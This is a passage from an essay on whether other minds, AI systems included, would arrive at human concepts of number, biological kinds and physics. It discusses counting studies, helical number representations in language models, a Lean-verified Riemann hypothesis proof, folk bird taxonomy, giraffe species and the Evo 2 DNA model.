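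Making two different numbers equal has a larger effect. If 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. Such systems can keep track of real things, although Minsky says they can't. We use one with seven numbers for the days of the week, in which five days after Thursday is Tuesday. Both this system and one that contains only "one", "two" and "many" resemble ordinary arithmetic but differ from it, and neither is more complicated. So arithmetic isn't as isolated as Minsky thought. These examples don't refute his narrower claim that any process that generates an endless series of different things contains the same counting machine.

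The experiment may also owe something to the choice of machine. A Turing machine works on a row of separate symbols with room for more at the end, and adding a symbol is one of the few things that a tiny machine can do there. There is a theorem that seems to help. For any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

for every $x$, where $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program in $U$ that produces $x$. Any two languages therefore roughly agree about which very complicated things are complicated. But $c$ can easily be larger than all of Minsky's machines, so the theorem guarantees nothing about things as simple as these. It is more reassuring that counting also turns up early in a quite different system. In the lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, there is no tape and everything is a function.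 The number three is the instruction to apply a function three times, and very few symbols are needed to write it.

A sceptic can object that the standard of simplicity is arbitrary. Lewis's point that any theory is simple in a suitable vocabulary applies to machines too, since an engineer could build one whose basic instructions include skipping every fourth symbol. Minsky had to judge which machines were interesting, and he admitted that whether two ideas are similar depends on what you want to use them for. His best defence is that brains and computers consist of physical parts, and that some processes take less matter and time than others. That makes simplicity less arbitrary, but it limits the argument to minds in a universe like ours. Minsky described his arguments as very weak.

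### Why there is only one arithmetic

Nearly a century earlier, Richard Dedekind had proved a precise version of the claim that survives. In modern form, his axioms of 1888 describe a starting number 0 and an operation $S$ that takes each number to the next. Different numbers have different successors, and 0 is not the successor of any number. The last axiom is induction:

$$\forall X\,\big[\,0\in X\ \wedge\ \forall n\,(n\in X\rightarrow S(n)\in X)\ \rightarrow\ \forall n\,(n\in X)\,\big].$$

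By induction, if a set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, then it contains every number. This rules out extra numbers that one could never reach by counting up from 0. The week fails the axioms of arithmetic because its first day follows its last. "One, two, many" fails because "many" comes after both "two" and itself.

Suppose an alien has numbers that satisfy the same axioms, starting at $0'$ and with successor operation $S'$. Pair our 0 with $0'$, and whenever $n$ is paired with $n'$, pair $S(n)$ with $S'(n')$. The set of our numbers that have a partner contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains all our numbers. The same reasoning shows that every alien number has a partner. No two numbers share a partner, because neither sequence returns to an earlier number. Sums match as well, because the rules $a+0=a$ and $a+S(b)=S(a+b)$ determine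 every sum. Mathematicians call two systems that match in this way isomorphic. Dedekind's theorem is that all systems satisfying his axioms are isomorphic, which is why leaving out 4 only renames the numbers.

This result depends on applying induction to every set of numbers, which is what makes the theory second-order. First-order arithmetic, a weaker theory that logicians often prefer, applies induction only to properties expressible in terms of addition and multiplication. In the 1930s Thoralf Skolem showed that this weaker theory is also true of "non-standard" systems with additional numbers. One can show this by adding to the theory a new name $c$ and an infinite list of claims $c>0$, $c>1$, $c>2$, and so on. Any finite selection of these claims is true of some ordinary number. By a basic theorem of first-order logic, if every finite selection of claims is true in some system, then the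 whole list is true in some system. In that system $c$ is larger than any number one could count to, yet every theorem of first-order arithmetic still holds. Two minds could therefore accept the same first-order axioms while only one of them had these extra numbers.

The existence of non-standard models of arithmetic may not matter much in practice. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no computer program can carry out addition in a countable non-standard model, so a mind that adds by following a program must be using the ordinary numbers. One objection is that a program has to finish in a finite number of steps, and the meaning of "finite" is itself in dispute. The philosopher Charles Parsons argued in 1990 that if two speakers each accept induction for any property the other can express, including the property of being what the other calls a number, they can prove that their numbers match.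 But they would first need to understand each other fairly well.

Even if these difficulties are resolved, Dedekind's theorem is conditional. Minds that have an endless series of numbers all have the same one, but a mind might never construct such a series. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent, solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific that sensed only the movement, temperature and pressure of the water, and he thought it would have nothing to count. It could presumably count its own pulses, but it would need a reason to care about the total.

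### People without exact numbers

Some human communities also have little use for exact totals. The Pirahã, who hunt and gather in the Brazilian Amazon, have words that Peter Gordon (2004) took to mean roughly "one", "two" and "many". Gordon laid out up to ten objects and asked people to put down the same number of batteries. The participants were accurate up to two or three and estimated larger numbers, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the target. That is less than half an object when the target is three, but 1.2 objects when it is eight, which makes eight hard to tell from nine.

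Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) concluded that Pirahã has no word for exactly one. When they showed speakers ten spools of thread and gradually took them away, some speakers used the supposed word for "one" when as many as six remained. But Pirahã adults could match a row of spools with the same number of balloons almost perfectly as long as they could see the spools. They made mistakes when the researchers hid the row or turned it so that the objects no longer lined up. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found errors even in the simplest matching task in another village, and suggested that the people in Frank's study had benefited from earlier attempts to teach number words there. If so, even matching objects one to one may be partly a learned skill.

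The Munduruku, also in Brazil, have words for numbers up to about five. Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) tested 55 speakers and compared them with ten French speakers. When Munduruku speakers were asked how many dots were on a screen, they used their words for three and above loosely, and used the phrase for five, "a hand", for some larger numbers too. They were nearly as good as the French at judging which of two groups of 20 to 80 dots was bigger. The two groups of speakers differed in exact subtraction. The researchers showed some dots going into a can and some coming out, and asked how many remained. The correct answer was never more than two, but Munduruku speakers did much worse as the starting number increased.

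These studies suggest that people everywhere have a rough sense of quantity, as many animals do, but need a tool such as number words, fingers or a tally for exact numbers beyond three or four. So Minsky was probably too quick to say that every growing mind must come to count. But people who do develop exact numbers agree about them more than people agree about colours. Berinmo and English speakers draw colour boundaries in different places, whereas no known counting system gives two and two a different total. Counting systems can start a new unit at different numbers and still give the same sums. The Maya wrote numbers in base 20, the Babylonians used base 60, and the Yuki of California counted in eights by using the spaces between their fingers.

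The concept of exact number seems to depend on circumstances more than on history or the body. To develop it, a mind needs separate things that last long enough to count and a reason to keep track of them, as people have with debts or herds. Those conditions are easy to meet, so many minds would probably have the concept, though not necessarily all.

### Blocks, sticks and steps

George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez give the body a much larger role. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that people understand arithmetic through metaphors based on four physical activities: collecting objects, building things out of parts, measuring with sticks and moving along a path. Each metaphor makes some ideas easier to understand than others. A collection of minus three blocks makes little sense, but on a path, minus three can be the point three steps behind the start. Multiplying by −1 is then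 like turning round, and doing so twice leaves you facing the way you began. Lakoff and Núñez conclude that the only mathematics we can have is a product of human brains and bodies, and that belief in any other kind is a matter of faith.

Their account of how people learn arithmetic may well be right, but it doesn't follow that arithmetic is about blocks and paths. Gottlob Frege warned against this kind of inference in 1884, insisting that describing how an idea arises in the mind does not define it. The four activities have little in common physically, yet three and two make five in all of them. That would be a strange coincidence if each metaphor contributed its own content to arithmetic. Dedekind's theorem explains the agreement, because blocks, sticks and steps all provide a first item and always a next one. And once someone has defined prime numbers, 8,191 is prime regardless of any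 fact about human bodies.

Lakoff and Núñez have a better case about which parts of mathematics people develop and how they write it down. Base ten, for example, almost certainly comes from our fingers, though it also appears inside machines without fingers.

### Base ten inside language models

A language model turns each number it reads into a representation, a long list of values that it uses in later calculations. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied these representations in three models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B) as the models added numbers below 100. They found that numbers lie along a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Up to stretching and rotation, the position of a number $a$ is

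$$\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100,$$

with one cosine and one sine for each period $T$. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are all at the same point, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

The models add by combining rotations, somewhat like turning the hand of a clock. On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so adding 7 and 5 means turning 252 degrees and then another 180. The total is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2. The answer therefore ends in 2, and the other components determine the rest of the number.

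When Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for repeating patterns, the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added 100 partly because that pattern was strong and partly because people use base ten, so its presence is weaker evidence than the rest. To test whether the models use the helix, they interrupted a calculation and replaced the representation of one number with the helix's version of another. On average, this raised the model's score for the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they replaced the whole representation and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve instead. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in additional ways.

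Llama got 98% of the sums right by rotating circles, which is a way hardly anybody learns to add. A mind can therefore share the content of a concept with us while working with it by a method that would never occur to most people.

Different language models also represent numbers in very similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and ranked the repeating patterns in their number representations by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in every model, while representations of other pieces of text showed no such agreement. All these models learned from text in which people had written numbers in base ten, so the agreement may come from that shared notation and is not clear support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on one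 shared statistical model of reality.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in far simpler systems, and even in a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in ordinary text. Such a list contains no arithmetic, and the pattern presumably exists because people mention round numbers more often than others.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether networks with similar patterns could do similar things with them. They trained several networks on the same text and checked whether a simple classifier could work out a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored 85. An older design called an LSTM scored about 0, even though its period-10 pattern was stronger. This can happen because the pattern only requires numbers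 that end in 7 to have a different average representation from numbers that end in 8. If individual numbers are scattered widely enough around those averages, the groups overlap and the classifier can't separate them. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the Transformer's pattern survived but its score fell to chance.

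They also trained networks only on addition. The results depended on the tokeniser, the program that splits a network's input text into pieces. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split them into blocks of three, and networks trained with two optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network as it learns) all developed representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When the numbers had up to three digits, each number was a single piece, and the representations varied with the optimiser and the random starting point.

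The clearest evidence of where the periods come from is that they changed when Fu and colleagues changed the base. Networks that learned addition in base 15 developed periods of 3, 5 and 15, while those that learned it in base 16 developed no regular periods. The periods in language models therefore trace back, through the way we write numbers, to our ten fingers. Because these models all learned from human numerals, their agreement with one another is very little evidence about whether a machine that had never seen such numerals would represent numbers in this way.

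The base in which numbers are written doesn't change which claims about them are true, but it affects which ones are easy to notice. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, gives the example of testing whether 3 divides a number by adding up its digits. The digits of 471 add up to 12, which is a multiple of 3, so 471 is too. Someone might spot this rule from examples in base ten, but would be unlikely to in Roman numerals. The rule works for 3 and 9 because both divide 9, which is one less than ten. In base eight it works for 7 instead, so mathematicians who had eight fingers and counted in base eight would find multiples of 7 unusually easy to recognise.

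### Which definitions are worth having

Mathematicians can agree about what is true and still choose different definitions. Many used to count 1 as a prime number. They now exclude it, mainly because 6 would otherwise have infinitely many factorisations into primes (2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on), and many theorems would need an exception for 1. The change didn't depend on a new discovery about 1. An alien who kept the old definition could translate all our theorems, though some would become clumsier.

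There are far too many mathematical truths for any mind to collect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes mathematics as a network of everything provable from a set of axioms. Joining ten true statements in pairs with the word "and", then doing the same with the results, produces about a hundred million statements after three rounds, and none of the new ones is worth reading. Human mathematics is a tiny part of this network. Barkeshli and colleagues expect the contents of human mathematics to be partly a matter of chance, as the history of life is, even though the rules of proof constrain them heavily.

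Asvin G. suggests that a good mathematical concept is one that makes it quicker to find answers. One example is the question of whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying one arrangement after another would tell you almost nothing. But each domino has to cover one dark and one light square, and the missing corners were the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Colour wasn't part of the original question, and somebody had to think of using it. A creature that couldn't see colours could do the same by calling the squares odd and even.

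If concepts are good because they provide shortcuts, different minds have a reason to converge on definitions as well as truths, since a shortcut for one mind is often a shortcut for another. But how useful a shortcut is depends on the questions a mind asks and how much it can calculate. A machine that can check billions of cases may have little use for a concept that saves a person a week of work.

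The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far apart truth and useful concepts can be. Near a large number $x$, roughly one whole number in $\log x$ is prime, which gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to $x$. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the best version of this estimate is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

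$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

This function, when extended to the complex numbers, equals zero at some well-understood points and at infinitely many others. According to the hypothesis, all the others have real part ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several checking programs had accepted it, including some that outside programmers had written in different languages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof rests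 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This is about as strong as agreement on a mathematical truth can get. But it doesn't show that an AI would choose our definitions, because the AI had to prove a statement people had already written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes how the zeta function and the hypothesis became part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The communities used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the library.

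The proof itself could still contain concepts new to mathematicians, but the main ingredients people have identified so far are familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components. They include Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of equations with matrices, and theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Both are established tools, but the proof links about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts in a chain, a startling use of them. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Terence Tao had a similar first impression.

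The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas in this proof" and look to mathematicians to explain them. It is still unknown whether those ideas include definitions that people will want to keep. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, observes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but can now exist without that understanding. On this view, work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. Rubinstein has started writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright.

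Before this proof appeared, Asvin G. had argued that AI systems search with a fixed stock of concepts and can't yet create a new one while working on a single problem. Euler did this when he solved the puzzle of the Königsberg bridges by counting how many bridges met at each piece of land. Either AI systems can now create concepts this way, or existing concepts can take them much further than most people expected. The proof's familiar ingredients suggest the second explanation, although its 17 million lines could easily contain a new concept. Alpöge also guided Claude over several months, so Claude didn't choose the concepts alone.

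Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's checks confirmed proves exactly the same five theorems. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The truth of the theorems therefore did not determine how to organise the proof, and the shortest version was not the one its creators considered easiest for people to read.

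We could better test whether other minds would choose our definitions by letting AI systems choose their own. Among Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for a machine that can discover mathematics by itself is that it should propose new definitions, pick out a few as especially interesting and explain why. If several systems did this without having read any human mathematics, and arrived at prime numbers or something like the zeta function, that would be much better evidence than a proof of a theorem that people had asked for.

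## Species and other kinds of living things

Biologists, like mathematicians choosing definitions, can disagree about how to sort animals and plants without disputing any fact about them, because evolution has produced several sets of divisions that don't always coincide. Peoples who have never met tend to name the same kinds where these divisions coincide.

### 136 names for 137 birds

In 1928 Ernst Mayr, a German ornithologist, went to New Guinea to collect birds. He wrote down the local hunters' name for each bird beside its Latin one. He later told the Academy of Achievement that he had collected 137 species in one place and that the hunters had 136 names for them. The only mismatch was two species of dull green warbler that shared a name.

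In the 1960s Jared Diamond made a similar comparison with the Fore, another people of New Guinea. Ludwig reports in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* that 85% of the 110 Fore bird categories matched a scientific group exactly.

Brent Berlin, who had helped to propose the universal stock of colour categories, later studied folk taxonomy, the everyday classification of living things. He and his colleagues argued in 1973 that speakers of every language sort plants and animals into nested ranks. "Oak" belongs to the generic rank, which has the most names, usually around 500. "Tree", a life form, ranks above it, and narrower kinds such as "white oak" rank below. Berlin's team found that 61% of generic plant names in Tzeltal, a Maya language of southern Mexico, corresponded to scientific species. Eugene Hunn's figures for Tzeltal animals ranged from 44% to 92% depending on the method, and were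 highest for vertebrates. One such choice of method is whether to count a name as a match if it exactly fits a genus, a group of related species.

People also reason with these names in similar ways. *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998) describes an experiment with 12 Itzaj Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest and 21 people from Michigan. Each answered more than 50 questions of the form "if all black vultures can catch a certain disease, can all other birds catch it?" Both groups readily extended a fact about one kind of oak to all oaks, but were much less willing to extend a fact about oaks to all trees. The Americans did this even though most of their compatriots can't tell a beech from an elm. Atran concludes that people are born expecting the living world to divide at about the level of oaks and vultures. That may be right, but the people in Michigan could also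 have learned to expect this from field guides and biology teachers.

### What the eye contributes

Although Mayr and his hunters had separate histories, they had the same kind of eyes. Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, tried to find out how much shared perception matters. They studied bird names in Anindilyakwa, Tlingit and Zapotec, unrelated languages from Australia, Alaska and Mexico. Between 71% and 88% of the generic categories perfectly matched a 1974 scientific checklist.

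Wilson and Kemp then tested what best predicts whether two birds share a name. The 1974 checklist, which relies mainly on visible features and behaviour, did better than an evolutionary tree and better than the checklist's 2023 edition, which draws on modern work on descent. If folk names simply tracked descent, a more accurate account of descent should have predicted them better. Adding body measurements such as beak length, as a rough guide to how alike two birds look, improved the predictions further. A seven-language version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* reports the same pattern. Still, the two editions of the checklist perfectly matched almost the same number of folk categories, so fifty years of new science have done little to separate zoologists' groups from everyday ones at this level.

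Agreement is most convincing when local people noticed a division before scientists did. The Iban of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, which botanists treated as one until a genetic study in 2022. Irula people in southern India recognised eight grasses of the genus *Tripogon* where botanists had seven, and DNA confirmed that the extra one was a separate species. The Irula can't have copied this division from botanists, and the DNA test didn't depend on how the grass looks to people.

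Agreement is weaker for creatures that people find harder to see or less interesting. A single folk name for an invertebrate can cover an entire scientific order or more. Some categories serve only a practical purpose, such as the Tzeltal *bol lu'*, which covers all mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown. The broadest categories vary most. Anindilyakwa has no word for birds alone and groups them with bats and most insects. *Birds*, a survey of bird names in the languages of Oceania, cites a Kwaio category from Solomon Islands that includes birds, butterflies, moths, bats, dragonflies and one kind of frog. *The Evolution of Inclusive Folk Biological Labels* finds that the meanings of words like "plant" and "animal" often vary among 23 groups in southwest China, and argues that such words usually keep a stable meaning only where institutions maintain it.

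### One giraffe, four or eight

Mayr had a good explanation for his hunters' success. At a single place and time, the gaps between species are usually obvious because the intermediate forms are dead or live somewhere else. Naturalists who compare populations across a continent, or over a million years, can't count on such clear gaps.

Biologists also need to decide what a species is. Mayr's biological species concept defines it as a set of natural populations that breed with one another and not with others. The phylogenetic concept defines it as the smallest branch of descent with lasting differences from other branches. The ecological concept, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976, defines it as a lineage with its own ecological niche. He had oaks in mind, since some regularly exchange pollen with neighbouring species yet stay distinct.

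Giraffes show how much the choice can matter. Zoologists treated them as a single species for more than 260 years, with up to nine regional subspecies. In August 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) recognised four species, as Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. The IUCN's reviewers had started with eight lineages and considered genes, skulls, and barriers such as rivers and rift valleys, according to Mongabay. Fred Bercovitch, a conservation scientist who took no part in the review, would recognise all eight.

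The case for four is partly about breeding. Winter, Fennessy and Janke (2018), in *Limited introgression supports division of giraffe into four species*, estimated that fewer than one giraffe per generation moves between the four groups and breeds. One migrant sounds like an arbitrary threshold, but it comes from a model by the geneticist Sewall Wright. In small populations, chance makes some gene variants more common and others rarer, so separate populations drift apart. Migrants pull them back together. If each population has $N$ breeding animals, and a fraction $m$ of them arrive from elsewhere in each generation, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations settles at about

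$$F_{ST}=\frac{1}{1+4Nm}.$$

The number of migrants per generation is $Nm$. The share is about 2% with ten migrants, 20% with one, and 71% with one every ten generations. The populations therefore become much more distinct as migration drops below one migrant per generation, but the curve is smooth and has no point where one species becomes two. Locke's argument from missing gaps, which fails for chlorine and argon, has some force here.

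Different tests give different totals.

| What makes two giraffe populations separate species | Likely number |
|---|---|
| They can't produce offspring together, even in a zoo | 1 |
| They rarely interbreed in the wild, and differ in DNA and skull shape | 4 |
| They have lasting differences of any kind | up to 8 |

*Heads up*, a 2024 study of giraffe skulls, notes that some of the four giraffe species have hybridised in captivity, though evidence of hybrids in the wild is mostly anecdotal. Mayr's definition concerns natural populations, so under it zoo hybrids don't settle whether the four are separate species. *Extensive population genetic structure in the giraffe* found in 2007 that even neighbouring subspecies hardly interbreed. Counting species by ecology would require evidence about whether the populations live in different ways, which skulls and coat patterns can't provide by themselves.

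About half the ancestry of reticulated giraffes, one of the four species, is northern and half is southern. *Genomic analysis reveals limited hybridization among three giraffe species in Kenya* found little recent mixing, which is consistent with this ancestry because populations can merge and later separate. Someone who counted giraffe species at another time might therefore have had a different answer. Rasmus Heller, a geneticist who worked on the ancestry study, told Zimmer that "Nature doesn’t fit nicely into species".

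### Bacteria, fish and trees

The biological species concept doesn't apply to bacteria, since they reproduce by dividing, without mating. They also pass genes to one another, sometimes between distant relatives, through viruses, direct contact or picking up loose DNA. This is one way resistance to antibiotics spreads. In 2002 Rodney Welch and colleagues compared three strains of *Escherichia coli* and found that only 39% of their combined proteins occurred in all three. Because genes move between bacteria, the genes in a single bacterium can have different family trees. Biologists usually build a tree of bacteria from a core set of genes that rarely move, and then choose how similar two bacteria must be to count as the same species.

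Some useful groupings, such as fish and trees, aren't even approximately branches of descent. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any branch that includes every fish also includes cows and people. Oaks are more closely related to strawberries than to maples, and palms are more closely related to grass than to oaks or maples. Plants have evolved trunks many times, because a tall plant gets more light than its neighbours.

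"Fish" and "tree" are still useful concepts. If you know that something is a tree, you know that it probably has a woody stem, lives for years, shades the ground and can cause damage if it falls. In one respect, "tree" may be more universal than "oak". Oaks exist because of a particular series of events on Earth, so we shouldn't expect to find them on another planet. But if organisms elsewhere stay in one place and compete for light from above, some of them will probably grow tall, and a biologist there would have a reason to group those together.

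### What holds a kind together

No feature is shared by all tigers and only tigers, in the way that having 17 protons is shared by all chlorine atoms and only chlorine atoms. A three-legged albino cub is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because of some mechanism. He called these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Tigers' properties stay together because tigers mate with one another, inherit genes from shared ancestors, and have bodies whose parts depend on one another. A cub with a grazing animal's teeth and a tiger's stomach would soon starve. A cluster can have exceptions and unclear boundaries, and the mechanism can weaken or break down, as it does when an isolated population starts to become a new species.

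Matthew Slater's version leaves out the mechanism and requires only that the cluster be stable. He compares the cluster to five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, you can expect to find the other two.

Ludwig uses this idea to explain why people with different interests recognise the same animals. Stamp collectors who sort by country will disagree with those who sort by colour, because a stamp's country tells you little about its colour. But people who classified animals only by how likely they are to attack and what to do when you meet one would still have a category containing only jaguars. Zoologists have the same category, although they look at entirely different properties.

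Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. If a forest contained equal numbers of animals with every combination, knowing five of an animal's features would not help you predict the other five. But if the forest had only twenty of those combinations, one for each species, a good choice of five features could distinguish all twenty species, because five features allow 32 combinations. An observer with different senses who noticed only the other five features might well arrive at the same twenty groups.

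### Bats among the birds

Dupré's pluralism about classification, which he calls promiscuous realism, fits the higher ranks better. The Itzaj Maya classify bats with birds. Ludwig points out that bats and birds typically share light bones, a keeled breastbone, a high metabolism, similar enemies, and a diet of fruit or insects, so the grouping reflects more than a single superficial feature. Both also spread seeds. Atran has suggested that the dense stands of ramon trees around Maya ruins may owe more to bats roosting there than to Maya who selected the trees. It helps to group bats with birds when studying how the forest regrows, and with mammals when studying how they feed their young.

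A sceptic might say that this concedes the argument, because calling a classification real adds nothing if it is real whenever it suits someone's interests. The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes close to this when he holds that there is no higher standard for judging concepts than the purposes of inquiry, which people set for themselves.

But interests alone don't explain why some categories work so much better than others. All you learn about a mushroom from its being *bol lu'* is that it is of no use to you, whereas you can learn many things about an animal from its membership in the Itzaj bird category, including some that nobody had in mind when the category formed. Interests also don't explain the jaguar case, where people who cared about different properties would still agree. Dupré wrote that there is no reason to expect folk kinds to converge on scientific ones, but the 92% match for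 Tzeltal vertebrates counts against that claim. If all real classifications were equally good, the match would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Pluralists therefore deny that there is one correct classification, without conceding that people invent the divisions. This still gives the sceptic some support, because two capable minds could divide living things differently and predict different things equally well without disagreeing about any facts. Some clusters are also reliable only locally. The Tzeltal category *tsa' wakax* covers small, brown, short-lived mushrooms that grow on grassland between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas, where the Tzeltal live, a few of these features are a good guide to the rest, but they probably aren't elsewhere, so a mycologist who studies mushrooms everywhere has little reason to adopt the category.

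### What a DNA model recovers

AI models that recognise species from photographs are usually trained on human classifications, so they are a poor test of whether another kind of learner would find the same groups. *BioCLIP* (2023) trained a model on 10 million images labelled with more than 450,000 taxonomic names. Its successor, *BioCLIP 2* (2025), used the TreeOfLife-200M dataset, with labels that placed each organism in the scientific hierarchy. When such a model puts a lynx near a bobcat, it has learned to do so from the labels.

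BioCLIP 2 also developed some structure that its labels didn't contain. Its representations of different species lined up with their ecological relationships, which matter so much to the Itzaj, and it kept variations within a species separate. This structure is better evidence than the model's accuracy at naming species, although photographs can reveal ecology trivially, because animals from the same habitat tend to have similar backgrounds.

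Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learned from DNA rather than pictures. It was trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* puts its training data at over 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. Knowing which organism a sequence comes from helps with prediction, so training encourages the model to identify it.

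Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tested whether the model also represents how organisms are related. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from a standard database. They measured how far apart two species are by the total length of the branches between them on the database's evolutionary tree, which its curators built from 120 genes. For each species, they fed Evo 2 random stretches of DNA, each 4,000 letters long, that together covered about 5% of the genome. They recorded the model's activity in one of its later layers and averaged it over the second half of each stretch. They chose the stretches at random so that two species wouldn't look alike just because the same gene had been picked from both.

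The researchers then searched for a simpler description of these averages, in which each species has ten coordinates and the angle between two species reflects their distance on the tree. The angles matched the tree distances very closely, with a correlation of 0.98, but the researchers had used the known tree to choose the coordinates, so some agreement was guaranteed. For a fairer test, they left out whole branches, about a fifth of the species at a time, and predicted the distances for those species. The correlation was still about 0.9.

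Evo 2 may be doing something fairly simple. Bacteria differ in how often particular letters and short combinations of letters appear in their DNA, and related bacteria have similar frequencies. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters could predict the ten coordinates with a correlation of about 0.9, so Evo 2 needn't have reconstructed any evolutionary history. The match is still real, because bacteria largely inherit these frequencies, which are therefore one more property in the cluster. A high correlation between distances is a weaker result than recovering the tree itself, since it could hold even if many of the finer branches were in the wrong order.

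Evo 2's agreement with biologists doesn't depend on human eyes, unlike much of the agreement about birds. It isn't fully independent, since the biologists' tree also comes from DNA. Evo 2's training data may even have included some human classification, because the code released with it has a tool that tags a sequence with its organism's lineage. Random stretches of DNA agree surprisingly well with a tree built from 120 selected genes, given how freely bacteria exchange genes. Averaging over many stretches probably hides most of the exchanged ones.

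*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that Evo 2's representations also correspond to other biological features. They resemble those of GenomeOcean, a DNA model trained separately, and a linear transformation can largely convert one model's representations into the other's. Both models learned from life on Earth, so this is evidence that learners in the same circumstances converge.

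None of this work shows that Evo 2 has a concept of species. Goodfire's researchers sorted the DNA by species before averaging it, so they couldn't test whether the model would draw the same boundaries. An evolutionary tree doesn't determine species boundaries either, so biologists with an excellent tree of the giraffes still have to decide how many species are on it.

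## Force, quarks and the concepts of physics

As far as we know, oaks and giraffes exist only on Earth, but electrons are the same everywhere. Physicists on another planet would therefore study much the same things as physicists here, so physics seems the science most likely to lead them to human concepts.

### Physics without quarks

In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), the philosopher Ian Hacking gave the question its usual form. If the results of an investigation are correct, would any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject have to contain or imply them? Inevitabilists answer yes and contingentists answer no. Hacking asked only about successful investigations because everyone agrees that physicists could have failed.

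Much of the debate has been about quarks. A proton consists of two up quarks, each with an electric charge of +2/3, and one down quark with a charge of −1/3, for a total charge of 1. A neutron has one up quark and two down quarks, whose charges add up to 0. Nobody has ever isolated a quark, so the evidence for quarks is indirect. In the late 1960s, for example, physicists at Stanford fired electrons at protons. More electrons bounced off at wide angles than would have if a proton's charge were spread smoothly through it, which suggested that they were hitting something small inside.

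Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist, argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that high-energy physics could have been just as successful without quarks. He said physicists repeatedly had to choose which experiments to trust and which theories to develop, and that the evidence never forced their choice. *State of the field*, Kinzel's survey of the debate, quotes his remark that they could in principle have decided by tossing coins. Quarks had a serious rival in the 1960s, Geoffrey Chew's "bootstrap" theory, which held that protons, neutrons and their relatives are all made of one another and that none is more basic than the rest.

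The physicist Steven Weinberg, by contrast, thought that physicists would eventually reach the same final theory wherever they started, because of what he called the "pull of reality". He accepted that governments might stop paying for particle physics, so he believed its results were inevitable only if the research continued.

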